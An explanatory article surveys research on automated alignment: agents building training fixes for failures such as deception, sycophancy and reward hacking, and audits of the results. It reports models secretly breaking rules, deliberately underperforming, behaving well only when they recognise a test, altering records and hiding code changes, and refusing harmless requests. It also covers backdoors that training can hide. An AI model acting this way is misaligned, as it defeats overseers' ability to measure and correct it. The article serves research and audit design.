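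Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, and could read one another's findings. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitoring model then checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. ReSI's search for training recipes is similar, but these agents could invent their own methods.

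The score for benchmark $b$ is the share of the possible improvement that the new model achieves,

$$c_b = \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}$$

where $s_b^0$ is the old score and $s_b$ the new one. A rise from 60% to 80% therefore closes half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of $c_b$ over the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

Most of the 1,601 proposed methods used familiar techniques. About 56% used supervised fine-tuning and 28% used preference training, while RL was rare because it takes too long. For data, 94% filled in templates, 88% drew on public datasets and 74% used the target model's own output. More than half included matched pairs of examples that differ only in the feature that matters. For instance, the best method against deception planted a statement in a passage and asked the model to continue. The model had to accept the statement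 in the version where it was true and correct it in the version where it was false.

The choice of loss could matter more than the choice of data. In a side experiment on sycophancy, agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap, even though they could construct any data they liked. They closed 18.7% when they could also use distillation from a frozen copy of the model, and 26.4% with no restriction. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once.

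### How far the fixes extended

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, across the ten failures, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they could see. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten held-out tests, and the selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The team then ran Petri, an auditing program in which one language model invents scenarios, talks to the target and looks for misbehaviour. In these audits, the selected methods reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure.

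Chen and colleagues chose held-out tests in which the failure arises in the same way as in the benchmarks. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, for example, and expect that a fix for one may not fix the other. The results therefore show that a fix carries over to new material of the same kind, but not that training on lies told under pressure makes a model honest in general.

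Even this result depended on using several benchmarks. When a team of agents had access to only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second. On a third, it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%. Three other teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and almost none of their gains carried over to the others.

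A higher benchmark score also didn't always mean a better audit result. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in Petri, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. The agents' later improvements seem to have raised benchmark scores more than they improved behaviour. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they checked only four methods on each of two failures.

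The check on general ability used 300 questions on academic subjects, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 tests of following instructions. A method failed only if the new model's 95% confidence interval fell entirely below the old model's, so a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points after training against reward hacking. A developer would probably not release a model with losses this large, and "largely preserves" is a generous description of the effect on general ability.

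Refusal could also inflate the safety scores. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents worked on ten safety problems at once. The best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6 on a combined measure of improvement. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0, but the team rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected methods in that run, 69 failed the check for such refusals.

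### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in AI safety research and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The team carried out each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours.

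The team does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted a plan and could not revise it after seeing a result. Revision matters a great deal under this scoring rule, because an idea that improves two benchmarks but leaves a third unchanged scores zero, and an agent that sees this can correct it on the next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is luck.

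In Anthropic's summary, the size of the agents' advantage over human researchers depends on whether averages or best methods are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The two best deception methods both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it.

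Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference in 30 further runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. Building the benchmarks is the harder part, since an agent can't improve a score that nobody has defined. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research has no such score, and that automated work on it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

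In the most striking result, Claude Sonnet 5 built training data for a stronger target, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its normal alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions against that audit and kept the best, so the 65% measures success on the test it was working towards. The released model may be further ahead on a test that neither model was trained for.

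### Models that recognise the test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises an audit would pass all of these tests. This problem was central to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. *Scheming* means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. As a measurable substitute for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

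Researchers used a method called deliberative alignment to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a written set of principles against deception and covert action before they act. They tested the models in more than 180 environments, covering 26 kinds of situation, chosen to be far from the training data. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

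The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The team tested whether this belief affected behaviour and found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions, while unawareness increased them. They could not rule out that awareness explains part of the drop in covert actions after training. Training on the principles probably taught the models something, since the rates fell so far in such varied situations, but nobody can tell how much of the drop came from recognising the test.

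Later evidence is mixed on what it means when a model says it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A model's mention of testing therefore doesn't prove that the test changed its behaviour, and a model that doesn't mention testing may still have noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

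### Keeping the audit useful after training

Recognition explains how training can spoil an audit. Let $q$ be the share of audit scenarios that the model recognises as tests, $m_T$ its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises one, and $m_R$ its rate when it doesn't. The audit then measures

$$q\,m_T + (1-q)\,m_R$$

Suppose the model recognises 20% of audit scenarios and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. The audit then measures a misbehaviour rate of 8%. If training on similar scenarios raises the share it recognises to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 1%. The model still misbehaves in 10% of the situations it doesn't recognise, which are the ones that matter for users.

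This can happen without the model scheming. It may have learnt to be cautious when it sees a certain style of story. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of overfitting from deliberate good behaviour under test, and argues that no amount of observation within the same test can tell them apart. The developer therefore needs evidence from outside that test.

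One way to test a retrained model is to use scenarios reserved before anyone writes training data. Chen and colleagues kept theirs under a separate user account that the agents could not read. But a reserved test becomes less reliable if developers also use it to choose between models. Chen's team used the held-out benchmark to help select methods for further testing, so they treated it as validation data. For the final test they relied on Petri, which had played no part in the selection. A developer who repeats the cycle needs new reserved scenarios for later rounds. These scenarios should also test for the fault in situations that the training data doesn't cover. If the newsletter failure leads to training on email, the reserved set could test whether the assistant hides mistakes in a spreadsheet.

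Changing the auditor also helps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented and judged the scenarios in the study's main Petri audits, so any habits in its storytelling or blind spots in its judgement affected every result. Another model, or a team of people, would have different habits and blind spots. New scenarios have already revealed other misbehaviour. After reporting substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found models altering records and hiding code changes.

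Developers can also compare the audit with real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) counts how often models mention a test unprompted, and separately asks them to tell audit transcripts from deployment transcripts. Records of ordinary tasks help to show whether the signs of a test come from the task or from the simulated environment. Developers can make the environment more realistic, but a high-stakes task may still look like a test because models rarely do such work in practice. Searches of real-use records can also be incomplete. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems, and later found another incident in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

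Researchers can also examine the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes while producing a response. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic analysis of a model that almost never misbehaved in tests. When researchers suppressed the activations associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour increased. This is stronger evidence than the model's own remarks, although suppressing activations may have other effects. The method also requires access to the weights, which outside auditors often lack. A detector that reads activations may also respond to the format of a prompt instead of the model's awareness of being tested.

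Looking inside the model matters most when training has hidden a behaviour without removing it. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that adversarial training can leave a deliberately implanted behaviour in place while making it harder to elicit. A later replication on two Llama models, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that the outcome depends on the model, the optimiser used to implant the behaviour, and whether the model learnt it together with written reasoning. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original study. The 2024 result is therefore evidence that training can hide a behaviour, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary retraining does so.

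*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method based on the model's internal activations on an open reconstruction of the 2024 set-up. The group of prompts that the method ranked highest closely resembled the real trigger, but none of them produced the hidden behaviour. An auditor who read only the model's replies to those prompts would have found nothing wrong.
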